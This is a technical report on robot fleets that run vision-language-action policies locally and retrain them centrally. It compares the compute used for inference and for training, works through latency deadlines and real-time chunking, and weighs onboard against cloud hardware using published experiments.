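# Robots that act locally and learn centrally: splitting inference and training compute in embodied AI

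## What it means for robots to act locally and learn centrally

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence for machines that sense and move in the physical world. Many of these robots now choose their movements with a trained model called a policy, which turns what the robot senses into what it does. A policy needs computing for both inference and training. Inference is running the policy to choose actions, which continues for as long as the robot works. Training, which sets the policy's parameters, can happen elsewhere and at another time.

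A robot that acts locally and learns centrally runs its policy on a small computer in its own body or on a nearby server. A training cluster in a data centre gathers recordings from all the robots that share the policy (the fleet), uses them to retrain it and sends the new version back. The chip maker NVIDIA (2024) organises its robotics products around this division, with one computer for training, one for simulating robots and a compact one that the robot carries for inference. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this description because it sells all three, but many research systems are divided in roughly the same way.

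### One turn of the loop

*SOP* (2026) describes a training system from the robot maker AgiBot. In one of its tasks, a two-armed robot restocks a grocery shelf. The details below follow that system.

The policy takes in camera images, arm positions from sensors in the joints, and a line of text describing the task, and it outputs a short sequence of movements. The robot carries them out, senses again and reruns the policy until the item is on the shelf, the robot has failed, or the time limit has passed. The whole attempt is called an episode, and the robot's computer stores its sensor data, the policy's outputs and the result. If the robot is about to fail, a human supervisor can take the controls and correct the problem, and the computer records that intervention too. Interventions are valuable because they pair a situation the policy handled badly with an example of handling it well.

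At the end of the episode, the robot uploads the recording. The cluster adds it to a shared pool of episodes from the whole fleet and keeps training the policy on examples from that pool and from an older set of human demonstrations. This lets each robot's policy improve from other robots' mistakes. At short intervals, the cluster publishes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy's parameters. In *SOP*, a new checkpoint usually reaches the robots within seconds or tens of seconds, and each robot switches to it only between episodes so that no recording mixes two versions of the policy.

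Acting and learning have very different time limits. A robot reaching for a freezer door needs its next movement within a fraction of a second, but it can wait much longer for the newest checkpoint. If it runs its policy onboard, it can keep working with the old checkpoint when the connection drops.

### The policy and its training

Recent fleet experiments mostly use vision-language-action models, or VLAs. The name comes from *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind project. *RT-2* trained a vision-language model, which accepts images and text and produces text, to produce movements as if they were words. Each action was a string of eight whole numbers that specified whether to stop, how far to shift the hand along three axes, how far to turn it in three directions, and how far to open the gripper. Knowledge from the web let the robot follow commands and handle objects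 that its own training recordings had never included. Its physical skills were still limited to those in the recordings, so web data did not remove the need for data about robots moving.

RT-2 produced one action per inference. Many later policies produce an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to predict the next *k* joint positions at once. Their system recorded 50 steps a second, so one inference could cover a full second of movement with a chunk of 50 steps. But executing chunks one after another can make the motion jerky, so they instead ran the policy at every step and averaged the overlapping predictions, which gave up the saving in computing.

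Training has two phases. Pretraining gives the policy breadth. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA that the company Physical Intelligence pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, from many tasks and several kinds of robot. Post-training then makes the policy reliable at particular jobs, and the fleet loop mostly serves this phase.

Either phase can use imitation learning or reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, the policy copies recorded actions, usually a person's. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, adjusts the model's parameters so that, given the sensor readings from a moment in a demonstration, it predicts the movement the person made next. In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes the choices that led to good scores more likely. Amin and colleagues point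 out that imitation can at best match its demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can exceed them, for instance in speed, but it needs a way to score attempts and a supply of them, including bad ones.

Training data for robots is hard to get. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, notes that the language model GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) scraped from the internet, and that no comparable public stock exists for robots. People often make demonstrations by teleoperation, steering the robot through a task with hand controls. Every hour of this occupies both a robot and a person, but a robot already working in a shop produces recordings as a by-product.

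### Why a policy drifts off course

Another reason to record the policy itself at work predates VLAs. Suppose a policy trained by behavioural cloning makes a mistake at a fraction ε of steps in the situations its demonstrators met. If that rate held throughout an episode of *T* steps, the policy would make about *T*ε mistakes.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why a robot trained on demonstrations can make far more mistakes than its error rate per step suggests. A skilled person rarely knocks a carton over while shelving it, so the demonstrations contain hardly any fallen cartons. Once the policy knocks one over, the cameras show a scene unlike the training data, so its next choice is likely to be worse and to lead to an even less familiar scene. A mistake at any of the *T* steps can cause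 up to *T* others, so with an error rate of ε per step, the expected number of mistakes can grow as *T*²ε rather than *T*ε. For an episode of 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, *T*ε is 0.1 mistakes, while the worst-case bound is 100. Most tasks presumably stay below the worst case, but Ross and colleagues cite problems where the quadratic growth occurs.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), lets the policy control the robot. An expert then supplies the right action for each situation the policy reached, those examples join the training set, and the cycle repeats. The training set now includes fallen cartons. If an expert could recover from any single mistake at a cost of at most *u*, the extra cost falls to roughly *uT*ε, with ε now measured in the situations that the policy itself reaches. With *u* = 5 and the same error rate, the extra cost in the example is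 0.5 instead of 100. Action chunks also help, since a chunk of *k* steps leaves *k* times fewer decisions at which to go wrong, but they don't add the missing situations to the training set.

On-policy experience is data that robots collect while running the policy being trained. It can't be collected in advance because it depends on the policy's mistakes, which change with each checkpoint. Even a large, fixed set of demonstrations becomes outdated as those mistakes change, so the system has to keep collecting new data from the robots.

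### The argument for large fleets

None of this yet requires many robots. One robot and one cluster would make a loop. The case for a fleet is an argument about cost and speed:

1. Acting is cheap. Each robot needs only enough computing to run the policy.
2. Learning is expensive, but the fleet pays for it once.
3. Every robot benefits from every other robot's experience, since all of them run the same policy.
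4. So more robots mean faster learning, at a lower cost for each.

If acting takes *a* units of compute per robot and retraining takes *C* for the whole fleet, then each of *N* robots accounts for *a* + *C*/*N*, and together they collect *N* hours of experience every hour. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, call the result a "data flywheel". The fleet encounters much more of what the policy will face in use than the small part any one robot encounters. Training on this experience improves the policy, which the robots then use to collect broader experience. *SOP* makes the boldest claim, that "each additional robot accelerates policy improvement".

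Each premise is an empirical claim open to doubt, so this report tests each one below. Some policies need little compute to act. *Bimanual Manipulation Within an 8 GB Budget* (2026) reports on one with about 52 million parameters that runs on an entry-level robot computer. By contrast, the largest version of RT-2 had 55 billion parameters, too many for any computer the robot could carry, so Brohan and colleagues ran it on a cloud service at one to three actions a second. More recently, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, needs two data-centre GPUs to run in real time.

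The retraining cost *C* may also change as the fleet grows. The *SOP* experiments used four training GPUs with smaller groups of robots and eight with ten robots, to handle the extra data, but they did not establish that eight were necessary.

The benefit of sharing experience is harder to judge in advance because it depends on how alike the robots and their surroundings are. The hundredth robot working on the same shelf may record very little that the other ninety-nine have not. The argument also leaves out human labour. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), the largest of the recent experiments, operators marked each episode as a success or a failure and then reset the scene, work that grows with the number of episodes.

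Some researchers doubt that robots will learn mainly from real fleets. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects progress to come from large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning in simulation. If that is right, adding robots would matter much less than adding simulators.

### Where the idea came from

Pooling robot experience is an older idea than any of these models. James Kuffner, then at Google, coined the term "cloud robotics" in 2010, according to the Aspen Institute's *Robots with the Heads in the Clouds*. His 2010 slides, *Cloud-Enabled Humanoid Robots*, propose a store of robots' histories, outcomes and learned skills that all robots could share. Today's loop still pools experience, but it runs inference on the robot, whereas Kuffner wanted to move the heavy computing elsewhere so that the robot could be cheaper and lighter, with a longer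 battery life, much like a netbook.

Google's grasping experiments were the first on a large scale. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) ran between 6 and 14 robot arms at a time for two months and collected over 800,000 grasp attempts. They used this data to train one network to predict, from a camera image and a proposed movement, whether a grasp would succeed. Two to five times a second, a controller used the network to score candidate movements and chose the most promising. The arms differed slightly in camera position and finger wear. These differences helped because the network had to learn a way of grasping that did not depend on one arm's exact geometry.

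Two years later Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, used seven arms and 580,000 grasps, collected over several weeks, and added reinforcement learning. Old and new grasps went into a shared store, and a separate group of machines trained a single network on them. The resulting policy succeeded on 96% of grasps with previously unseen objects. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) reports that the policy reached 86% with stored data alone and 96% after another 28,000 grasps, collected while training continued. Those extra grasps amount to about 5% of the 580,000, which fits the argument about on-policy data. Grasping is a forgiving test, however, because the robot could check its own success by dropping the object and comparing camera images. The network was also small, with about 1.2 million parameters, thousands of times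 fewer than RT-2.

The software pattern came from work on games and simulated worlds. In *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018), many "actors" each fetch the latest parameters, run the policy for a stretch, and send the recorded experience to a central "learner". Acting and learning don't wait for each other, so the learner may be several updates ahead of the policy that produced the data. *IMPALA* includes a mathematical correction for this lag. The system processed 250,000 frames a second, over 30 times as many as an earlier single-machine method. Physical robots cannot run faster than real time, so at 30 frames a second each, it would take more than 8,000 of them to match that rate.

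For some years, large robot models were mostly not trained in this kind of loop. RT-2's robot data, for example, consisted of demonstrations collected with 13 robots over 17 months, not the model's own attempts. That changed in late 2025, when Amin and colleagues retrained a large VLA on its own attempts and human corrections. On some of their hardest tasks, the robot did more than twice as much work per hour and failed about half as often. It also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. They specialised the policy for one task at a time.

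In 2026 several groups moved to fleets that share and retrain one VLA. *SOP* used ten robots, Wang and colleagues used 16, and *Learning from Fleet Experience* used up to 96. The last was a project of Tsinghua University, Infinigence AI and AgiBot, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Tsinghua, Infinigence AI et AgiBot entraînent 96 robots réels à apprendre* (2026). It centralized inference as well as learning, since the robots sent their observations to the cloud and inference ran there.

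## How much computing acting and training each need

The case for large fleets rests on two claims about cost: acting is cheap, and training is expensive but the fleet pays for it once. Rough arithmetic is enough to check both. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication, and two rules of thumb turn the size of a model into FLOP:

- inference ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens
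- training ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

In a VLA, most tokens stand for small patches of a camera image rather than pieces of words. Running the model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6. It starts with the same calculation to get the model's prediction, then works backwards from the error, calculating at each layer how the error depends on the layer's inputs and on its parameters. Each of these two calculations takes about as much computing as the original one. These estimates ignore the work of comparing tokens with one another and assume that every parameter processes every token, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

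### One robot for a year

Suppose a robot runs a VLA with 3 billion parameters that reads 1,000 tokens for each action chunk. The robot computes two chunks a second and works eight hours a day, every day of the year. The model size and token count are typical. π0, the policy in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, is about that size, and its vision encoder turns each of three camera images into a 16 × 16 grid of tokens, for a total of 768. The other 232 tokens allow for the instruction, the joint positions and the movements.

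| Period | Inference compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| One chunk | 2 × (3 × 10⁹) × 1,000 = 6 × 10¹² |
| One second | 1.2 × 10¹³ |
| One eight-hour day | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| One year | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |

π0 produces a chunk by starting from random numbers and refining them in several passes, which sounds expensive. It adds little if only a small part of the model repeats. Ten passes over 30 movements through a part with 300 million parameters would cost about 3% of the chunk's total.

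The research group Epoch AI estimates that training took 6.1 × 10²² FLOP for π0, 1.1 × 10²³ for the open model OpenVLA and 5.8 × 10²³ for NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5, including the training of the language and vision models inside them. The example robot would have to work for almost 800 years to use 10²³ FLOP, and about 800 such robots would use that much in one year.

Model size doesn't affect this comparison, because a bigger model increases the compute for acting and training in the same proportion. A fleet's inference compute overtakes training compute once the robots have processed three times as many tokens as the training run. The fleet size needed to reach that point depends on how much the robots run the model and how long the model trained. About 260 robots would be enough if they never stopped. It would take about 1,600 at one chunk a second instead of two, and about 4,600 with GR00T-N1.5's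 training budget.

Sharing training across more robots can reduce the compute per robot only down to what each robot uses for inference. If each robot uses *a* for inference in a year and *N* robots share training compute *C*, each robot's share is *a* + *C*/*N*. The two terms are equal at the crossover of 800 robots. With 8,000 robots, inference makes up 91% of each robot's share for the year, so adding more robots can reduce that share by at most 9%.

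A single training run may be too low a figure for *C*, because developers also run experiments and train models that they discard. In a separate comparison of three AI companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for a minority of research and development compute. It is unclear whether robotics companies follow a similar pattern. If one of them used two FLOP on experiments for every FLOP in the final run, the crossover would triple to about 2,400 robots. Acting takes little compute for one robot, but for a fleet of several thousand it probably takes more than training does.

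### Retraining while the robots work

The 10²³ FLOP run happens once, but a fleet that learns from its own experience keeps training. In its largest experiment, *SOP* used eight H100s, a type of NVIDIA data-centre GPU, for ten robots. An H100 performs at most just under 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at the precision typical for training, and training programs achieve only part of that. If they achieved 40%, the eight GPUs supplied about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second of training compute per robot, 26 times what the example robot uses for inference.

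*Learning from Fleet Experience* used much less computing power per robot. Its cluster had 48 A800 GPUs, in six servers of eight, for 96 robots, and an A800 is about a third as fast as an H100. The same GPUs handled both training and inference. The training settings specify one training worker for every four robots, or 24 workers in total. If each worker occupied one GPU, 24 GPUs trained the policy and at most 24 ran it.

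| Experiment | Robots | Training GPUs | Training GPUs per robot | Training compute as a multiple of inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SOP*, one robot | 1 | 4 H100 | 4 | 130 |
| *SOP*, four robots | 4 | 4 H100 | 1 | 33 |
| *SOP*, ten robots | 10 | 8 H100 | 0.8 | 26 |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | 96 | 24 A800 | 0.25 | 2.6 |

The last column assumes 40% of peak speed throughout and two chunks a second. The 96 robots probably ran inference only once a second, since each received 1.88 kB of actions a second, about the size of one chunk of 30 movements with 16 numbers each. At that rate, their multiple would double to about five.

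Even so, compute per robot differed nearly tenfold, because the clusters for ten and for 96 robots delivered almost the same total, about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. "One GPU per robot" therefore describes one experiment and is a poor rule for planning. Neither project varied the number of GPUs while keeping the fleet the same.

How much computing a fleet needs for training, relative to acting, depends on how often the cluster reuses each recording. Training on one moment takes three times as much computing as acting on it, by the 6 and the 2 in the rules. If the cluster trained once on every moment at which a robot ran inference, the multiple would therefore be 3. But the robots move at 30 steps a second, and training can use any step as the start of a chunk. For a robot that computes two chunks a second, training once on every step would raise the multiple to 45. *SOP* falls between 3 and 45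 with four or ten robots and is far above 45 with one, although many of its training examples came from older demonstrations. It also kept the model's language layers fixed, which removes part of the backward calculation, so the same GPUs could have processed more examples than the rule of 6 implies.

Training also stops when the run ends. Training runs in *SOP* normally lasted three hours, which comes to 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight GPUs at the assumed speed. Ten example robots use that much for inference in about ten working days. If they needed a three-hour session every day, retraining would use roughly ten times as much compute as acting. With one session a quarter, acting would use about nine times as much as retraining. How often a mature fleet needs new training affects the compute budget more than the exact number of GPUs does, but none of the experiments ran long enough to establish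 it.

The compute needed for retraining also weakens the claim that a fleet only has to learn once. *Learning from Fleet Experience* set its training workers in proportion to its robots, so *C* grew with *N* and each robot's share stayed the same. A cluster of fixed size would lower that share as the fleet grew, but it would use a smaller fraction of what each additional robot records.

FLOP counts alone don't show how much hardware a buyer must pay for. If each of the 96 robots had requested one chunk a second, they would have needed only about 8% of the peak speed of 24 A800s. But inference rarely runs near peak speed, because the GPU spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory and has to respond to robots promptly. The project may therefore have used as many GPUs for acting as for learning, even though acting took perhaps a fifth of the arithmetic. DreamZero, which runs on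 two data-centre GPUs, would need more GPUs per robot for acting than the ten-robot experiment used for retraining.

### Robot models and the frontier

Epoch AI found that the largest models for robotic manipulation (handling objects) typically train with about 1% of the compute of frontier models in other fields. It estimated training compute for 26 models that developers had tested on real manipulation tasks. It then fitted one trend line to the 14 that were among the five largest at their release, and another to frontier models. On 6 August 2025, the trend lines were at roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for manipulation models and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for frontier models. Both had been rising four- to fivefold a year since 2018, so the gap was not closing.

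The 1% figure is rough and probably overstates robotics' share. The 90% confidence interval around the manipulation trend spans a factor of about 20. The largest manipulation model from 2025 in the data used 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 0.3% of the estimate for xAI's Grok 4 from the same summer. The trend line is higher partly because it includes PaLM-SayCan, a 2022 system that used a large language model as a fixed component and that Epoch AI calls a major outlier.

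Most of the compute in these totals also went to training that had little to do with robots. Epoch AI counted the full training history of any parameters that affect the robot's actions, so RT-2's total includes the vision-language model it started from and the models used to build that one. Of ten models Epoch AI checked, GR00T-N1.5 used the most compute for training on robot tasks specifically, at about 10²³ FLOP. The totals leave out the compute used to generate artificial training data, which can be large. NVIDIA's biggest Cosmos model, from a family that generated data for an earlier GR00T, took an estimated 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

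Lack of access to chips probably does not explain the gap, since many of the strongest manipulation systems come from laboratories that also train frontier models. Epoch AI attributes the gap to scarce robot data, and possibly to hardware. Its conclusion about data is informed opinion, based on correspondence with robotics experts and on public commentary.

The available robot datasets are small relative to frontier training budgets. Understanding AI reports that the largest open collection of robot demonstrations, ABC-130K, contains 3,500 hours. At 30 recorded steps a second and 1,000 tokens a step, training a 3-billion-parameter model once on all of it would take about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. A budget of 10²³ FLOP would cover 15 passes, and a frontier budget of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cover nearly 30,000. Neighbouring steps look almost the same, so even the first pass contains much less information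 than the token count suggests. A frontier budget would still cover nearly 3,000 passes over a private collection ten times as large.

A larger vision-language model could use some of that compute, but the benefit may be small. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) describes robotics laboratories as mostly scaling their own models on their own data. The small vision-language models these laboratories build on are already good enough for their tasks in a robot, such as parsing commands.

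### Improving a model without enlarging it

The compute needed for inference depends on a model's size, not on how long it was trained. A developer who expects to run thousands of robots therefore has a reason to choose a smaller model and train it for longer. Suppose the developer halves the example model to 1.5 billion parameters and doubles the training tokens. Training still takes 10²³ FLOP, but each robot needs half as much compute for inference.

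Scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's performance and its size, data and compute, can help estimate whether the smaller model would be as good. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024) lists the values that Kaplan and colleagues found for language models. Prediction error was proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076 and to the amount of data raised to the power −0.095. Halving the parameters would therefore raise the error by about 5%, and doubling the data would lower it by about 6%. Each figure applies only when the other quantity is not the bottleneck, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other, but they show why training a smaller model on more data is attractive. The figures are also for predicting text, and a robot's prediction error can fall without a matching rise in the share of tasks it completes.

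A common way to combine the two effects is

error = *E* + *A*/*P*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *P* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the error that no model could remove. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. More training on new data shrinks only the last term. As that term approaches zero, the error settles at *E* + *A*/*P*^α, and only a larger model or a better design can reduce it further. In robotics the supply of data may well run out first. *D* means fresh tokens, and the tenth pass over a recording teaches a model less than the first.

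Distillation gives a small model better targets to learn from. The developer trains a large model, the teacher, runs it on many recorded situations, and trains a small model, the student, to reproduce its outputs. A demonstration contains only the movement a person made, whereas the teacher can supply a range of acceptable movements with a probability for each, even for recordings that contain no demonstration.

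Suppose a 30-billion-parameter teacher labels one robot-year of observations for a 3-billion-parameter student. By the two rules, running the teacher and training the student would take about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. A robot that runs the student instead of the teacher saves about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP a year, so a fleet of two would save more than that initial compute within a year, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. The student might need several robot-years of observations, but a large fleet would still make up the extra compute quickly.

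A teacher can also be a policy trained for a single task instead of a large model. *SOP* describes an earlier method, RLDG, that uses reinforcement learning to train a separate policy for each task, then trains one general policy to imitate the recordings those specialists produce. The drawback is that each new task requires training a specialist first.

The student inherits the teacher's mistakes unless something else corrects them, and it has to fit what it learns into fewer parameters. This may not matter for a narrow job. The policy in *Bimanual Manipulation Within an 8 GB Budget* has 52 million parameters, less than a fiftieth as many as the example model. A model for a robot that has to work in many homes or shops can't be shrunk as much.

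Heavier pretraining seems to help robots, up to a point. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) cites a Toyota Research Institute test that compared a fine-tuned pretrained model with single-task specialists over 1,800 attempts on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. The pretrained model matched or beat the specialists on nearly all tasks. But Rivière and Denain find that the best systems still need task-specific fine-tuning for hard tasks, and that few demonstrations show a robot coping with new objects or surroundings.

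*SOP* compares types of training data more directly. When a model had been pretrained on half of the project's robot data, another 80 hours of human demonstrations raised its success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%. Three hours of on-policy experience with human corrections raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. The model was the same size in both cases.

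## Choosing where the robot's model runs

A policy can run in three places. The first is a computer in the robot's body, often an NVIDIA Jetson module (Thor is the current generation, Orin the previous one). The second is a server on the same site, which can hold larger GPUs and serve many robots over a cable or Wi-Fi. The third is a distant data centre, which has the most computing power. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, lists the main limits as memory, power and cooling onboard, variable network and queueing delays for a local server, and long-distance delays and outages for the cloud.

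### Which parts can leave the robot

A robot runs several control loops at once, and some tolerate much more delay than others. Motor controllers correct the position of each joint hundreds of times a second. The policy chooses a new action chunk perhaps twice a second. Some robots also have a planner, a larger model that breaks an instruction such as "clear the table" into steps, and it can take a second or more.

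Motor control and emergency stops belong onboard, because they must work when the network doesn't. Planning is the easiest part to move off the robot. In *Where Does a Robot Think*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Fong and Shan (2026) point out that a robot can keep acting on its last plan while it waits for the next one. They also list safeguards for any robot that takes commands from a server: onboard timers that detect when the server's signal is late or missing, and a rule that the robot rejects commands older than a set limit.

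The disagreement is mostly about where the policy should run. The policy is often too large to run comfortably on the robot, but its output has to reach the motors on time.

Splitting a policy between a server and the robot is rarely a good compromise. In a VLA such as π0, the server could run the large part that interprets images and text, and the robot could run the smaller part that produces movements. The small part needs the large part's intermediate results, and Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* that downloading them would take 44 ms over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 ms over 5G. Running all of π0 on a Jetson Thor would take about 53 ms. A planner and a policy are easier to separate because the message between them can be as short as a line of text.

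### The deadline for the next chunk

Suppose a policy outputs chunks of *H* movements, the robot makes one movement every Δ*t* seconds, and it requests a new chunk every *s* movements. At each request, the current chunk has *H* − *s* movements left. The new chunk must therefore arrive within

deadline = (*H* − *s*) × Δ*t*

π0.5, the successor to π0, outputs 50 movements for a robot that makes 50 a second. If the robot requests a new chunk every 25 movements, the deadline is half a second. That has to cover the whole chain: capturing the images, sending them, waiting for a free GPU, running the model and returning the movements.

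A robot that misses the deadline stops in the middle of a task. Many earlier systems stopped after each batch of movements and stood still while the model computed the next. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, note that these pauses slow the robot down and make it move differently from the demonstrations the policy was trained on.

A robot that meets the deadline can still be acting on old information. Just before a new chunk takes over, the age of the image it is acting on is the time taken by *s* movements plus the delay. With a request every 25 movements (500 ms) and a delay of 120 ms, the image is 620 ms old. An item on a conveyor belt moving at 20 cm a second would travel about 12 cm in that time, and another 200 ms of network delay would add 4 cm. For a task like this, running the policy more often can matter more than running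 it closer to the robot.

A policy that reacts to every new image can tolerate much less delay. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that acted ten times a second with a total delay of about 40 ms, including 30 ms from the cameras and only 5 ms from inference. With inference raised to 60 ms, the robot's motion became jittery and its performance fell substantially. A cloud connection could easily add that much delay, as *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) puts the average round trip at about 100 ms.

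### Hiding the delay

Computing the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one removes the pauses, but the two chunks may conflict. For example, the current chunk might take the arm over an obstacle and the next one under it. Switching halfway makes the arm jerk, and averaging the two could send it into the obstacle.

Black and colleagues' solution, real-time chunking, works as follows:

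1. The computer starts on the next chunk while the robot is still moving.
2. It estimates how many movements, *d*, the robot will make before the result is ready, using the longest recent delay.
3. It fixes the first *d* movements of the new chunk to match the ones the robot is about to make anyway.
4. It generates the rest from the latest image, so that they continue smoothly from the fixed part. Where the two chunks overlap, it also favours the old plan, less strongly for movements further ahead.
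5. When the new chunk arrives, the robot skips the fixed part and carries on.

The method works with existing policies that refine random numbers into movements, and it needs no retraining. The extra calculation raised π0.5's inference time from 76 to 97 ms.

Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking with π0.5 on six two-armed tasks, including folding shirts, making a bed and lighting a candle with a match. They ran ten attempts for each setting, 480 in all, and added 100 or 200 ms of delay to some of them. With real-time chunking, the robot's work per minute did not fall, even with 200 ms added. When the robot paused between chunks instead, it slowed steadily as the delay grew. Averaging overlapping chunks failed completely with added delay, because the arms shook enough to trigger a protective stop.

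On a computer that handles one request at a time, the method works only if *d* is at most half the chunk, which for π0.5 is 25 movements, or 500 ms. The computer can't start a chunk until it has finished the last, so *s* must be at least *d*. The old chunk must also last until the new one arrives, so *s* can be at most *H* − *d*. The method also doesn't shorten network or queueing delays, as *PhyAI* (2026) points out. It makes a late chunk fit the robot's motion, but the chunk is still based on an old image. This probably mattered little in Black and colleagues' experiments, since a shirt on a table doesn't move on its own.

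Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, found much less tolerance for delay in simulation. On 40 tasks with a simulated arm, real-time chunking succeeded in about 75% of attempts with no delay, but only about 20% with a delay of 20 movements. The simulation used SmolVLA, a smaller model than π0.5, and the arm used all 50 movements of each chunk, so it acted on even older images. These differences may explain much of the disagreement with the real-robot results, but the simulation is still a good reason not to assume that real-time chunking will hide a 400 ms delay on a new task.

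Other methods try to compensate for the old image. *VLASH* (2025) calculates where the robot will be when the chunk starts and gives the policy that position, but this can't account for an object that someone else has moved. The most robust method in Agouzoul's comparison added a second model, with 32 million parameters, that uses the latest image to adjust the large policy's choice before every movement. With a delay of 20 movements, this method still succeeded in about 58% of attempts. Running the small model before all 50 movements of a chunk raised the compute per chunk by 75% over SmolVLA alone. But at 50 movements a second, the small model would need only about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP a second, so it could plausibly run onboard while the large policy ran elsewhere. The server would have to send it some of the large policy's internal results with each chunk.

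### Delays on different hardware and networks

Jiang and colleagues at NVIDIA calculated how long π0 would take to run in different places, including the time to send the images and return the movements.

| Where π0 runs | Connection | Calculated latency |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor in the robot | None | 53 ms |
| B100 data-centre GPU on site | Wi-Fi 7 | 8 ms |
| B100 on site | 5G | 28 ms |
| B100 on site | 4G | 73 ms |
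| B100 in a data centre | Wired, fast | 23 ms |
| B100 in a data centre | 4G, then a slow link | 273 ms |

A server responds faster than the Thor except over 4G or a slow link to a data centre. The Thor is slower largely because it reads parameters from memory at 270 GB a second, compared with 8,000 GB a second for the B100.

These figures are best cases. When Jiang and colleagues compared their predictions with carefully optimised software on a consumer GPU, the software reached 73% to 83% of the predicted speed. They also treated each network's delay as constant, but delays on real networks spike. The 4G and 5G totals leave time to send only about 47 kB of images per request, roughly a tenth of their raw size, so they depend on compression.

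Every latency in the table is below the half-second deadline in the earlier example, so average latency is not enough to decide where to run a small VLA doing unhurried work. The slowest replies and the robot's battery matter more. Average latency becomes more important with a larger model. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a hypothetical 16.7-billion-parameter version of π0 would run 2.1 times a second on a Thor, taking nearly the whole half second even with perfect software.

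### What happened on real hardware

In *Offload or Overload*, Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, measured the effect on a real task. They fine-tuned π0.5 to control a pair of low-cost arms. The arms had 70 seconds to pick up a roll of tape, pass it from one to the other and put it in a box. The team made 20 attempts with each computer, all with real-time chunking on. The A100, an older data-centre GPU, was in the cloud, with a round-trip latency below 15 ms.

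| Computer | Time to compute a chunk | Successful attempts | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 in the cloud | 60 ms | 16 of 20 (80%) | 34 s |
| Jetson Thor | 144 ms | 16 of 20 (80%) | 34 s |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 440 ms | 6 of 20 (30%) | 42 s |

With the Orin, the arms ran out of movements before the next chunk was ready, so they kept stopping and starting. They failed while picking up the tape and handing it over, where an error of a few centimetres was enough to make them drop it.

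The Orin's result is hard to explain by chance. If it were as good as the Thor, a gap of ten successes in 20 attempts would appear in fewer than one in 200 repetitions of the experiment. The Thor and the A100 tied at 16 successes in 20, but that score is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between them. Still, these results are no reason to move π0.5 off a Thor for this task.

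Pohland and colleagues nevertheless conclude that onboard GPUs are inadequate, partly because a mobile robot needs more than one model. The software they tested for mapping, planning, navigation and manipulation needs about 50 GB of memory in total, which is too much for their 32 GB Orin but fits in the Thor's 128 GB. Building a detailed map of a room took 59% longer on the Thor than on the A100, which matters in a place that changes quickly. Microsoft sells cloud computing, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its product did not outperform the Thor on the tape task.

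Their evidence on network delay is weaker. They ran π0.5 on a DGX Spark, a small workstation, and added a variable delay that averaged 10 ms each way. Success fell from 80% to 70%, or two fewer successes in 20 attempts. The added 20 ms per round trip is unlikely to be the cause, since the Thor took 84 ms longer than the A100 with no fewer successes. The cause could be variation in the delay, because a few very late replies can do more harm than a small constant lag, or it could be chance. Obstacle avoidance fell further under the same delay, from 100% to 80%. If each figure again comes from 20 attempts, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

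### Power

An onboard computer also drains the robot's battery. Pohland and colleagues estimated how much for Stretch 3, a slim wheeled robot with one arm, a 216 Wh battery, and motors and sensors that use about 30 W. With only a 6 W computer for sending data, the battery would last six hours. They report that a large onboard GPU can drain it up to 160% faster, which implies a computer drawing about 64 W and a battery life of 2.3 hours.

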